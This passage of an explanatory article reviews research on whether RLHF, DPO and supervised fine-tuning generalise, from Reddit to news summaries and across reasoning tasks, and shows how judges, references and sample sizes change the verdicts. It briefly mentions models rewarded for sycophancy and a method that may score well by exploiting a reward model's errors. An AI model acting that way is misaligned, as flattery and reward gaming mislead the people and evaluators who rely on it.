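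Because of this difference in length, labellers rated the news summaries from 1 to 7 instead of choosing between pairs. The lengths overlapped too little for a correction like the one used on Reddit posts, so the researchers compared average ratings at each length. At similar lengths, the feedback-trained model nearly matched T5, a Google model trained on the news summaries. Based on the ratings, the feedback-trained model would probably have scored higher if it had written longer summaries.

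Stiennon and colleagues describe their model's news summaries as nearly as good as the references. That is a modest achievement, because their labellers rated even the first three sentences of an article above the reference. The model's lead over one trained only to imitate Reddit summaries is more important, but the feedback-trained model also learned from tens of thousands of human comparisons, which took labellers thousands of hours. The researchers did not have the resources to collect an equivalent set of high-quality summaries for the supervised model to imitate. Some of the lead may therefore come from the extra human effort rather than the training method.

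The researchers who introduced DPO repeated the test in 2023, with GPT-4 as the judge. They compared a DPO model with an RLHF model built from the same SFT model, and changed "forum post" to "news article" in the judge's prompt. They used the two sampling temperatures that had worked best on Reddit. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely next token.

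| Win rate against the reference | DPO | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts, temperature 0 | about 61% | 57% |
| News articles, temperature 0 | 36% | 26% |
| News articles, temperature 0.25 | 31% | 23% |

DPO still scored higher than RLHF on news articles, even though the RLHF model was trained on additional Reddit posts. The researchers called this initial evidence that DPO generalises about as well as RLHF. They gave no news results for the SFT model, so we can't tell from this test whether either method generalises better than imitation alone.

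### Comparing three systems

Kirk and colleagues made that comparison in 2024. They started from LLaMA 7B, a Meta model with seven billion parameters, and tested an SFT model, the same SFT model with best-of-16 sampling, and an RLHF model. Best-of-16 uses a reward model but no reinforcement learning, so it helps show whether the reward model or the reinforcement learning causes an effect. They chose their training settings using only data of the same kind as the training data, which is realistic because developers can't tune a model on requests that nobody has sent yet.

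For summarisation, they trained on Reddit posts and tested on both Reddit posts and CNN/DailyMail articles. For instruction following, they used models that another team had released with AlpacaFarm, a public toolkit for research on human feedback. A language model had written AlpacaFarm's training instructions, using a method called Self-Instruct. Kirk and colleagues tested these models on three sets of instructions:

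- New instructions generated in the same way as the training ones served as the in-distribution test.
- AlpacaEval, the first out-of-distribution test, combines instructions from several public datasets.
- Sequential Instructions, which the researchers generated for the study, contains requests with several linked steps. One asks for a summary of the Cold War's history, an explanation of its outcome and a discussion of its significance today.

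GPT-4 compared each summary with one written by a person, and each response to an instruction with one written by an OpenAI model. The generalisation gap is a system's in-distribution win rate minus its out-of-distribution win rate.

| Out-of-distribution test | Systems from highest to lowest win rate | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | Best-of-16, RLHF, SFT | Similar for all three |
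| AlpacaEval | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Similar for all three |
| Sequential Instructions | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Much smaller for RLHF |

RLHF beat SFT on every test set, familiar or new, so a developer who only wants the better model for new inputs would choose RLHF on this evidence. But on news and AlpacaEval, RLHF's score fell about as much as SFT's. RLHF did better there because it already scored higher on familiar inputs, and only the Sequential Instructions results clearly suggest that its performance falls less when the inputs change. Its lead on news also depends on GPT-4's judgement, since people rated the two models equal there in the small check described earlier.

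### Why scores fell on news

Best-of-16 and SFT had the same generalisation gap on summarisation, and Kirk and colleagues used this to investigate why scores fell on the new kind of text. Best-of-16 can only choose among summaries that the SFT model writes, so its score could fall because those summaries are worse, because the reward model chooses badly among them, or both. If both had happened, best-of-16 should have lost more than SFT did.

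The reward model matched human choices 75.8% of the time on Reddit summaries and 71.6% on news summaries. Labellers agreed with each other about 70% of the time on Reddit summaries and 66% on news, so even a perfect reward model would match them less often on news. Kirk and colleagues infer that the reward model may have generalised almost perfectly, and that the whole drop in performance came from the SFT model's writing.

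A rough calculation supports them. Suppose that one summary in each pair is really better, and that every labeller independently picks it with probability $a$. Two labellers then agree with probability

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

An agreement rate of 70% implies that $a$ is about 0.82, and 66% implies about 0.78, so a reward model that always chose correctly would match labellers about 82% of the time on Reddit and 78% on news. The actual reward model fell short of these rates by almost the same amount on both, about 6 points on Reddit and 7 on news.

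But the summaries in this check came from Stiennon and colleagues' models, so it doesn't directly show how well the reward model ranked 16 summaries by LLaMA. Kirk and colleagues suggest best-of-n sampling for cases where a reward model should generalise well, such as spotting toxic text. Its drawback is that it has to generate many outputs for every request.

### The loss of variety

Kirk and colleagues also found that RLHF made the summaries less varied. For each of 500 inputs, they sampled 16 outputs at a temperature of 1 and applied three metrics:

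- Distinct n-grams measures variety of wording. It counts the different sequences of one to five words, with an adjustment because longer texts repeat themselves more.
- Sentence-BERT diversity measures variety of meaning. A language model turns each output into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the score is 1 minus the average similarity between these lists.
- NLI (natural language inference) diversity measures logical variety. A model checks whether sentences from different outputs contradict or imply one another. More contradictions and fewer implications give a higher score.

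Each metric $D$ takes a set of texts and gives one number, and the researchers used it in two ways:

$$\text{per-input} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(O_i), \qquad \text{across-input} = D\big(\{o_1, o_2, \ldots, o_N\}\big)$$

Here $O_i$ is the set of 16 outputs for input $i$, $o_i$ is the first of them, and $N$ is 500. A model that writes 16 nearly identical summaries of each post has low per-input diversity, but its across-input diversity can still be high if its summaries differ from post to post.

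RLHF greatly reduced per-input diversity of wording and meaning. The reduction across inputs was much smaller, and the logical metric showed no meaningful difference. Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with five sizes of OPT, an older family of Meta models. The table shows two of the metrics for the largest model, which has 6.7 billion parameters.

| | RLHF | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Wording, per input | 0.07 | 0.79 |
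| Meaning, per input | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Wording, across inputs | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Meaning, across inputs | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The researchers interpret LLaMA's small loss of diversity across inputs as evidence of "mode collapse", a tendency to write in one style whatever the input. In the largest OPT model, this loss disappears on both metrics. The evidence that models trained with RLHF give nearly the same answer each time to the same request is much stronger than the evidence that they give similar answers to different requests.

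A stronger KL penalty lowered per-input diversity further and generally lowered win rates too, although it might be expected to restore some variety by keeping the model closer to its SFT version.

A person who wants one summary may not notice the loss of variety. It matters more to someone who wants several story ideas, or to a tester who needs many different prompts to probe a model for weaknesses. A win rate can't measure variety, because the judge sees only one output from the model at a time.

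### Mixed results and a stronger claim

Kirk and colleagues state in their abstract that RLHF generalises better than SFT to new inputs, especially as the shift between training and test grows. They are more cautious in their discussion, where they describe the results as mixed once they account for in-distribution performance. They say RLHF is clearly ahead only on the hardest shift in instruction following, and generalises about as well as SFT or slightly worse on easier shifts.

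The paper also describes its head-to-head evidence in two ways. In the results section, the researchers report that RLHF's win rate against SFT rose by about 3.5 points from the familiar instructions to AlpacaEval, and they take this as a sign that RLHF generalises better even on that easier test. In the discussion, they cite head-to-head results as part of the evidence that RLHF generalises similarly or slightly worse on easier shifts. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because the paper's only head-to-head results are for instruction following. In the slides for their conference talk, *Understanding the Effects RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, they list RLHF under "strong generalisation" and SFT under "weak", though they also write that the choice between them depends on the use.

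The OPT experiments are somewhat more favourable to the stronger claim. Kirk and colleagues divided the Reddit posts by length, sentiment or forum, trained on one part and tested on the other. On average, best-of-n generalised best and SFT worst, and the gap for RLHF shrank as the models grew. But these divisions are much milder than a move from Reddit to news, and only the division by length produced more than a negligible gap for SFT. The scores also came from a separate reward model trained on the same collection of human comparisons as the reward models used in training, so it may have shared their errors.

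### Later tests of preference training

The closest recent test is *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). It compared five ways of training on preferences, using two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. Two of the methods use reinforcement learning. PPO is the standard algorithm for RLHF, and GRPO scores each response relative to others to the same prompt. The other three, including DPO, learn from a fixed set of comparisons or ratings. GPT-5-nano, an OpenAI model, judged the outputs against the references. The table shows the results for Llama when all the fine-tuning used Reddit posts.

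| Training | Win rate, Reddit | Win rate, news | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |

All three preference methods in the table added at least 22 points to SFT's win rate on news, a much clearer benefit than in the earlier study. But ORPO, which combines imitation and preference learning in one step, scored 35.3% on news when applied after SFT, no better than SFT alone.

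Karouzos and colleagues conclude that DPO over-specialises in Reddit posts while GRPO avoids this, but both did about equally well on news. PPO's negative gap is not a sign of success either, because after PPO the model was worse at Reddit posts than the SFT model it started from. The researchers attribute this partly to unstable training.

Adding news examples to the supervised stage worked about as well as preference training on Reddit. An SFT model trained on both Reddit and news summaries won 57.3% of the time on news, without any preference training. A developer who knows what kind of text the model will be used on may therefore do better by collecting examples of it than by relying on generalisation.

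The highest scores came from training on news summaries written by a larger model, which the researchers treated as better than the references. Llama reached an 83.4% win rate on news by imitating these summaries, but its output became much less varied. On the Sentence-BERT metric, diversity was 0.46 for ordinary SFT and 0.24 for DPO, but only 0.07 to 0.08 for methods that learned from a fixed set of the larger model's summaries. About 10% of the resulting summaries opened with "The article discusses" and went on to say what the author argues or recommends, compared with about 0.2% of the human references.

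The judge did not penalise this formula. It had also preferred the larger model's summaries to the human references in 96.5% of a sample, so part of the 83.4% may reflect a preference for that model's style. Karouzos and colleagues compared the judge's ratings with people's only on question answering, not on news summaries.

For question answering, the researchers trained models on a Reddit forum for engineers and tested them on one for cooks. The gaps were mostly small. This may be partly because the judge did not penalise unsuitable answers. One user asked whether the vegetables under a roasting turkey add flavour. A model trained on the engineering forum explained how they soak up fat and prevent smoke and fires, and the judge rated this helpful. When the researchers told the judge to consider what people on a cooking forum expect, win rates for models trained only on engineering questions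 fell by 3 to 4 points.

Measuring separate qualities also weakens the case that RLHF generalises better overall. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) repeated the instruction-following tests with LLaMA 7B and a different judge model. It measured how often responses matched or beat the reference on accuracy and on conciseness, at two sampling temperatures.

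| Gap between AlpacaFarm and AlpacaEval, in points | SFT | RLHF with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 13.5 to 14.1 | 17.3 to 18.8 |
| Conciseness | 12.5 to 12.9 | 5.8 to 6.0 |

RLHF preserved conciseness on the new instructions better than SFT did, but lost more accuracy. On Sequential Instructions, the accuracy gaps were close to zero for both, with SFT's slightly smaller. Janiak and colleagues write that SFT generalised worst on accuracy and that this agrees with Kirk and colleagues, but their own figures don't support this for PPO. The preference-trained models had also learned from safety data that the SFT model never saw, so the models differed in more than their training method.

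Studies that propose new training methods often use the same transfer test, but their results can be hard to interpret. In *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024) trained Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on Reddit summaries and tested it on 1,000 news articles. GPT-4o preferred their method's summaries to DPO's about 80% of the time. When each method was compared with the human references, their scores were only about 6 points apart.

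The researchers write that GPT-4o narrowly preferred the models' summaries to the human ones, but in their table the human summaries win 53% of the time against their method and 59% against DPO. The table is probably right, because the opposite reading would make DPO the better method, which they deny. Comparing the methods only on news also can't show which generalises better, because one may produce better summaries on every kind of text.

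### Imitation and reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks

Since 2025, most of the debate over supervised and reinforcement learning has been about reasoning. Experiments on reasoning usually base the reward on an automatic check of the final answer, not on a model of human preferences. Their results are therefore evidence about how training generalises, but only indirect evidence about helpfulness.

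*Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes an influential study by Chu and colleagues, who trained a Llama model with 11 billion parameters on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task. Supervised training worked well on familiar versions of the tasks but poorly on new ones, while reinforcement learning improved performance on both. Starting with supervised training still helped, because it taught the model to give answers in a stable format. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reviews a similar result by Huan and colleagues. Models trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning also improved in other subjects, while those given supervised training often got worse at tasks that didn't involve reasoning. The same paper disputes the conclusion that supervised training generalises worse, reporting that ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can generalise as well as reinforcement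 learning, or better, with suitable data.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) criticises the earlier comparisons for using short training runs, data of uneven quality, and small or outdated models. It also points out that many of them tested whether a model kept its old abilities rather than whether it could apply what it had just learned to new tasks.

One of the most detailed challenges comes from Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other sets of reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised training did worse when the model saw one correct solution to each problem, but reinforcement learning had used eight attempts at each problem, both right and wrong. The researchers therefore gave supervised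 training more data:

| Data for supervised training | Approximate examples | Result on other reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One correct solution per problem | 15,000 | Worse than reinforcement learning |
| As many correct solutions as reinforcement learning found | 39,000 | Slightly worse |
| As many attempts in total, including wrong ones | 138,000 | About equal |
| The same number, with 90% from the model trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from a larger model | 138,000 | Better |

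Much of the apparent advantage of reinforcement learning therefore came from the amount of data. This strengthens the earlier doubt about the comparison by Stiennon and colleagues, because their supervised model had much less human help. But the best supervised model learned mostly by imitating a model that reinforcement learning had improved. The result suggests that supervised training can pass on those gains, but it doesn't suggest that developers could have produced them without reinforcement learning.

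Some of the poor results from supervised training may also be due to the format of the answers. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, one of Hou and colleagues' supervised models scored 1.1%, while guessing would give about 10%. A score that far below chance suggests that the model often didn't answer in the form the marking program required. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) reports results for Llama-3.1-8B after training on one task about its own behaviour. Across a wider set of tasks, every version that included supervised training scored below the untrained model, while every version trained only with reinforcement learning scored above it. The paper similarly suggests that supervised training fixed the model's answers in one format, while the other tasks needed several.

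These experiments used models with about 7 to 11 billion parameters. Karouzos and colleagues caution that the largest models may generalise differently and forget less.

### What counts as a new kind of text

News articles are out-of-distribution relative to the Reddit posts used for fine-tuning, but not relative to the model's pretraining data. CNN/DailyMail has been public for years, so more recent models may even have been trained on some of its articles and reference summaries.

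In the study by Karouzos and colleagues, the Llama model had a gap of 29.0 points between Reddit and news before any fine-tuning, while the OLMo model had a gap of only 2.6. These gaps can't come from specialising in Reddit summaries, because neither model had yet been fine-tuned on them. They may reflect the difficulty of the articles, the quality of the references, or each model's earlier training data. When a fine-tuned Llama model shows a gap of 25 or 30 points, most of it may therefore have existed before fine-tuning.

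A test can also be harder without being less familiar. Janiak and colleagues compared the test instructions with the training instructions by meaning and concluded that Sequential Instructions differs mainly in difficulty. Kirk and colleagues found a clear advantage for RLHF in the generalisation gap only on this test. Their result may mean that RLHF helps with requests with several parts, rather than that it helps more as inputs become less familiar.

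Some studies use "out-of-distribution" more loosely still. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025) applies it to four standard benchmarks, including AlpacaEval and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) also uses AlpacaEval this way for its dialogue models, but has no such test for its summarisation models, on the grounds that summarisation is a specialised task. Yet AlpacaEval takes some of its instructions from the Self-Instruct dataset, so for a model trained on AlpacaFarm, part of the test comes from a dataset closely related to its training data.

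The outputs can shift as well as the inputs. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) warns that DPO can perform worse when a model's own responses differ from those in the comparisons it learns from. This can happen even if every request resembles those in training, and a test on news articles would not isolate the effect.

"Out-of-distribution" is informative only when researchers say which stage of training they mean and what has changed, such as the topic, length, difficulty or expected form of the answer. Testing the model before fine-tuning shows how much of a performance gap already existed. Stiennon and colleagues' comparison with a model trained on news is similarly useful because both models summarised the same kind of articles, so the difficulty of news could not by itself explain a difference between them.

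## How the choice of measure changes the verdict on generalisation

Researchers use "generalisation" for several different quantities, so the same test results can support opposite conclusions about which of two models generalises better. All of these quantities depend on the reference texts, the judge and the number of inputs as well as on the models.

### Four measures

Let $w_{\text{in}}$ be a model's win rate against the reference on in-distribution inputs, and $w_{\text{out}}$ its win rate on out-of-distribution inputs. For a direct comparison of two models, let $h_{\text{in}}$ and $h_{\text{out}}$ be the first model's head-to-head win rates against the second on the same two test sets. Four measures of generalisation are then:

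- The absolute out-of-distribution win rate, $w_{\text{out}}$, is how often the model beats the reference on new inputs.
- The generalisation gap, $w_{\text{in}} - w_{\text{out}}$, is how many points the model loses when the inputs change.
- The share of the score retained is $w_{\text{out}} / w_{\text{in}}$.
- The change in head-to-head win rate, $h_{\text{out}} - h_{\text{in}}$, is how much the first model gains or loses against the second. Kirk and colleagues use this alongside the gap, and count the model whose rate rises as the one that generalises better.

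In an invented example, model A beats the reference on 60% of familiar inputs and 45% of new ones. Model B beats it on 40% and 27%.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute out-of-distribution win rate | 45% | 27% | A |
| Generalisation gap | 15 points | 13 points | B |
| Share of the score retained | 75% | 67.5% | A |
| Implied head-to-head win rate, familiar then new inputs | 69.2%, 68.9% | 30.8%, 31.1% | Almost equal |

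The head-to-head figures come from the Bradley–Terry model, which turns differences in quality score into chances of winning, as the reward model's loss does. If $s_A$, $s_B$ and $s_R$ are the scores of the two models and the reference, then

$$\log\frac{w_A}{1-w_A} = s_A - s_R, \qquad \log\frac{w_B}{1-w_B} = s_B - s_R$$

Subtracting one equation from the other removes $s_R$ and leaves the difference between the two models. Written as odds, A's head-to-head win rate $h$ is given by

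$$\frac{h}{1-h} = \frac{w_A/(1-w_A)}{w_B/(1-w_B)}$$

On familiar inputs, the right-hand side is (60/40) ÷ (40/60) = 2.25, so $h$ is 2.25/3.25, or 69.2%. On new inputs, it is (45/55) ÷ (27/73) = 2.21, so $h$ is 68.9%. By this measure, the two models generalise about equally well.

The gap and the share retained give different answers because the same loss of quality changes a model's win rate by different amounts depending on where it started. Suppose that a model's quality falls by one unit relative to the reference. If its win rate started at 50%, it drops to 27%, a loss of 23 points. A model that started at 90% drops to 77% and loses 13 points, while one that started at 10% drops to 4% and loses only 6. A model with a very low score therefore has a small gap however badly it generalises. The share retained instead makes low-scoring models look worse, since after the same loss of quality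 the model that started at 90% keeps 85% of its score and the one that started at 10% keeps 39%.

The choice of measure can also change the verdict on real results. In the Llama results from Karouzos and colleagues, four measures are evenly divided between the SFT model and the model trained with DPO after SFT. The DPO model has a higher win rate on news and retains more of its Reddit score (65% against 61%). But the SFT model has a smaller gap between its Reddit and news scores, and the DPO model's implied head-to-head win rate against it falls from 86% on Reddit to 71% on news.

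The measures agree more often when one model has a small lead on familiar inputs and a larger one on new inputs. In the test by Rafailov and colleagues, DPO led RLHF by about 4 points on Reddit posts and 10 on news. DPO also lost fewer points between Reddit and news (25 against 31) and kept a larger share of its Reddit score (59% against 46%). Its implied head-to-head win rate against RLHF rose from 54% on Reddit to 62% on news.

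The right measure depends on the question. Someone choosing a model to summarise news should mostly care about the absolute win rate on news. A researcher asking whether a training method makes models less sensitive to changes in input needs a measure of change, and the head-to-head rate is less distorted by the models' starting performance.

This distortion may also partly explain a conflict in Kirk and colleagues' results on AlpacaEval, where RLHF and SFT had similar gaps but RLHF's head-to-head win rate rose by about 3.5 points. If one model falls from 55% to 35% and another from 45% to 25%, both gaps are 20 points, but the better model's implied head-to-head win rate rises from 59.9% to 61.8%. Chance is another possible explanation, since the standard error of the change would be a little over 2 points even if the familiar test set were as large as AlpacaEval's 805 instructions.

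### When the implied rate is wrong

An implied head-to-head rate is only as good as the Bradley–Terry model. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, object that a single quality score forces preferences to be consistent: if people prefer A to the reference and the reference to B, they must also prefer A to B. Real preferences can go round in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Their alternative adds a term $c_{AB}$ that depends on the particular pair. In simplified form:

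$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B + c_{AB})$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are ordinary quality scores, and $c_{AB}$ is an extra term specific to the pair. Comparing A and B directly gives $r_A - r_B + c_{AB}$, while comparing them through the reference R gives $r_A - r_B + c_{AR} - c_{BR}$. The two results may differ, so the reference no longer cancels out. On RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, the extra term improved one small model's score by 1.23%, so circular preferences may be a fairly minor problem in practice.

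Variation among the references can cause larger errors. Suppose both models lose to half the references, which are very good, and beat the other half, which are very poor. Each model then has a win rate of 50%, which implies a head-to-head rate of 50%, even if A's output is better than B's every time. This may explain why Nath and colleagues found that GPT-4o preferred their method's news summaries to DPO's about 80% of the time, although the two methods' win rates against the human references, 47% and 41%, imply a rate of only 56%. Researchers should therefore compare models directly where they can.

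### Weaker references can hide a loss of quality

A win rate can change because the model's outputs get better or worse, or because the references do. On the log-odds scale, the two effects separate neatly:

$$\log\frac{w_{\text{in}}}{1-w_{\text{in}}} - \log\frac{w_{\text{out}}}{1-w_{\text{out}}} = (s_M^{\text{in}} - s_M^{\text{out}}) - (s_R^{\text{in}} - s_R^{\text{out}})$$

The first bracket is how much the model's quality falls on the new inputs, and the second is how much the references' quality falls. If both fall by the same amount, the win rate stays the same and the model seems to generalise perfectly.

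Suppose the references in the invented example are equally good on both test sets, so the whole fall comes from the models' outputs. The table shows what would happen if the same outputs were compared with weaker or stronger references on the new inputs.

| References on the new inputs | A's win rate | B's win rate | A's gap | B's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit weaker | 69% | 50% | −9 | −10 |
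| Equally good | 45% | 27% | 15 | 13 |
| One unit stronger | 23% | 12% | 37 | 28 |

With weaker references, both models seem to improve on unfamiliar text, although their outputs have become worse. Changing the references alone also changes how much smaller B's gap is than A's, from about 1 point in the top row to 9 in the bottom row. The implied head-to-head rate on the new inputs is 69% in every row.

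Collecting more comparisons would not solve this problem, because each one depends only on the difference between two scores for the same input. Comparisons can show that one summary of a news article is better than another, but not whether it is better than a summary of a Reddit post. The CNN/DailyMail references are often poor, but so are many of the summaries Reddit users wrote, and win rates can't show which set is weaker.

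One remedy is to have people rate the outputs and the references for both kinds of text on the same fixed scale, such as the 1-to-7 scale that Stiennon and colleagues used. This is imperfect because raters may expect different things of a news summary and a summary of a personal story. It would at least show whether raters scored the references much lower on one dataset.

### When the judge changes

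Changing the judge can reverse a ranking even when the inputs, outputs and baseline stay the same. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, Liu and colleagues compared two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and the simpler ReMax, by their win rates over the SFT model, using a public reward model and GPT-4 as judges. The table shows their results on Reddit summaries, with a calculation of how many inputs are needed to distinguish each difference from chance.

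| Base model and judge | PPO | ReMax | Difference | Inputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, reward model | 65.8% | 62.7% | 3.1 | about 1,800 |
| Pythia-2.8B, GPT-4 | 70.4% | 71.2% | 0.8 | about 25,000 |
| Llama-2-7B, reward model | 63.6% | 69.6% | 6.0 | about 470 |
| Llama-2-7B, GPT-4 | 68.4% | 67.9% | 0.5 | about 67,000 |

For both base models, the algorithm that won under the reward model lost under GPT-4. The same happened in both of the paper's dialogue comparisons, where ReMax led by 1.6 to 2.3 points under a different reward model but PPO led by 0.7 to 1.1 points under GPT-4.

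The last column uses the standard error of a difference between two win rates, $w_1$ and $w_2$, each measured on $n$ inputs:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{w_1(1-w_1) + w_2(1-w_2)}{n}}$$

The formula gives the $n$ at which the difference would be 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance. It treats the two win rates as independent, but both algorithms probably faced the same posts and tended to win on the same ones, which would reduce the standard error. If this halved the variance, the required sample sizes would also halve.

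Liu and colleagues give the size of the evaluation set as 86,100, but they don't state how many inputs they judged and they report no error bars. Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the 86,000 evaluation items in this dataset as pairs of summaries, and many pairs probably share a post. Kirk and colleagues give the number of posts in the test split as 6,447. Even if Liu and colleagues had judged all of these posts, the standard error would be about 0.8 points, so neither of GPT-4's differences would be distinguishable from chance.

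GPT-4's scores therefore give no real evidence that either algorithm is better. Whether the reward model's differences are real depends on the number of inputs, which is not stated. With 500 inputs, the standard error would be about 3 points, so the difference of 3.1 would mean little and the difference of 6.0 would be borderline. With 6,447 inputs, both differences would be clear. If GPT-4 were equally likely to favour either algorithm, its ranking would be the opposite of the reward model's in all four comparisons about one time in 16, which is unlikely but not remarkable.

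The size of the paper's main result also depended on the judge. Liu and colleagues propose an extra training step that finds the human comparisons behind a model's unsatisfactory responses and reduces their influence. Adding this step to PPO on Llama raised the win rate over the SFT model by 11.6 points under the reward model but by only 4.1 under GPT-4. The same reward model had helped select the unsatisfactory responses, so it was not an independent judge. With ReMax on Llama, however, the step brought a larger gain under GPT-4 than under the reward model.

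### Different judges on different datasets

*Don't Forget Your Reward Values* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a disagreement that bears more directly on generalisation. Its method, value-based calibration, trains a model so that the difference in probability between two responses reflects how far apart their reward scores are, whereas DPO uses only which response is better. The table shows the new method's lead over DPO, measured as wins minus losses as a percentage of all comparisons.

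| Judge | Dialogue | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Public reward model | 17.4 | 12.8 |
| GPT-4 | 6.5 | 20.9 |
| People | 7.0 | 17.0 |

Mao and colleagues describe the gains under the reward model as roughly equal on the summary and dialogue datasets. When GPT-4 or people judge the outputs, the gain on summaries is more than twice the gain on dialogue. Whether the method's advantage appears to carry over from one task to the other therefore depends on which judge is used.

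The researchers' explanation is that their own reward model, which they used in training, was less accurate on dialogue (67.8%) than on summaries (73.3%), so it gave the method less reliable feedback there. This fits the results from GPT-4 and people, but it doesn't explain why the public reward model gave the method such a large lead on dialogue. The public model had a similar design and had learned from the same two datasets, so it may have shared the training reward model's errors and given the method higher scores for exploiting them.

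The human results only weakly support GPT-4's. Two PhD students judged responses to 100 randomly chosen prompts, so each lead has a standard error of at least 6 points. The 10-point difference between the datasets could easily be due to chance.

Mao and colleagues also tested their Reddit-trained models on CNN/DailyMail. Their method beat DPO on 54.3% of articles, lost on 37.8% and tied on the rest, and they took this 16.5-point lead as evidence of superior generalisation. The judge was probably GPT-4, since the reward-model comparisons had no ties. If so, the lead had shrunk from 20.9 points on Reddit, and the method's win rate against DPO, counting ties as half a win, had fallen from about 60.5% to 58.3%. The result supports choosing the new method for news, but DPO generalised slightly better when measured by the change in win rate, if that change is more than chance.

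Changing the judge can reverse which method has the larger generalisation gap. When Kirk and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgements with people's on 25 inputs per model and dataset, the gap was 16 points for RLHF and 32 for SFT using GPT-4's win rates, but 18 for RLHF and 10 for SFT using people's. These gaps have standard errors of roughly 10 to 14 points, so this comparison can't settle which method generalises better.

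### How many inputs a claim needs

Claims about generalisation need more data than claims about a single score because each subtraction adds error. The table gives approximate standard errors, in percentage points, for win rates near 50%, assuming independent measurements.

| Inputs in each test set | One win rate | One model's gap | Difference between two models' gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 14 | 20 |
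| 100 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 6,447 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

In the invented example, the two gaps differ by 2 points. Distinguishing that difference from chance would take about 8,900 inputs in each test set. Testing both models on the same inputs usually reduces the number needed, and researchers can then estimate the error from the difference between the models on each input.

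Many published comparisons are far smaller. Sun and colleagues wanted to make RLHF outputs more varied without making them worse. GPT-4 compared the variety of outputs for 50 inputs, and people did the same for 25 of those. A win rate near 50% would therefore have a standard error of about 7 percentage points for GPT-4 and 10 for people. They measured quality on a much larger sample, 2,000 inputs per dataset, but scored it with the reward model they had used in training.

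The table also doesn't show how much results vary when the same model is trained again with a different random seed. Kirk and colleagues saw little of this variation in SFT and RLHF, but more in reward models. A study that trains each model only once can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the seed, however many inputs it tests.

### Temperature, length and baseline

The sampling temperature can matter more than the training method. In Rafailov and colleagues' study, DPO's lead over RLHF depended on the temperature, because DPO held up better at high temperatures. Reusing the best Reddit temperatures for the news test was realistic but may have favoured one model. Kirk and colleagues ran best-of-16 at a second temperature as a useful check, and its gap still matched that of SFT.

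Length limits can have a similar effect. Mao and colleagues allowed up to 72 tokens for Reddit summaries and kept this limit for news articles. A model that tries to write more for a longer article may lose because its summary is cut off mid-sentence, while a model that always writes briefly is unaffected.

The baseline can also change between test sets. Liu and colleagues measure win rates over the SFT model, so a constant win rate on new text would mean only that the trained model got worse at the same rate as the SFT model. In Kirk and colleagues' instruction-following tests, the reference responses came from the same OpenAI model whose outputs the SFT model had learned to imitate. The SFT model would therefore win only about half the time even if it imitated those outputs perfectly.

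### What a study should report

Readers need the following information to check a claim that one model or training method generalises better than another:

- The measure that the claim rests on, which the researchers should choose before seeing the results.
- The number of wins, losses and ties for each model on each test set, so that readers can calculate the other measures.
- Direct head-to-head results on both the familiar and the new inputs.
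- The scores of the model before fine-tuning and of a simple baseline, such as copying the opening sentences.
- Ratings of the references on a fixed scale for both kinds of text.
- The number of distinct inputs, how the researchers selected them, the number of training runs, and the standard error of the difference that the claim depends on.
- The judge's exact version and prompt, how it handled ties and the order of the outputs, and whether it shares training data with the reward model used in training.
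- A comparison of the judge with people on both kinds of text, showing the direction of their disagreements.
- The temperature, the length limit, the average length of the outputs on each test set, and the share of outputs that the limit cut off.

Publishing the inputs, outputs and individual judgements would cover much of this list with little extra work. Readers could then recalculate the measures and their errors, or repeat the comparison with a different judge.

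## What a helpfulness score leaves out of alignment

Anyone who takes a high helpfulness score as evidence that a model is well aligned relies on three premises:

- The score tracks real help.
- It does so in the situations the model will meet in use.
- Being helpful either amounts to being aligned or reliably accompanies the rest of alignment.

Earlier sections gave reasons to doubt the first two. Raters can reward sycophancy and prefer outputs that are no more helpful to them, a win rate doesn't measure loss of variety, and good results on Reddit posts are weak evidence about other text. But even if a score had none of these faults, and a model with a high score really did give people what they needed wherever they used it, that model might still not be aligned.

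### The case for equating the two

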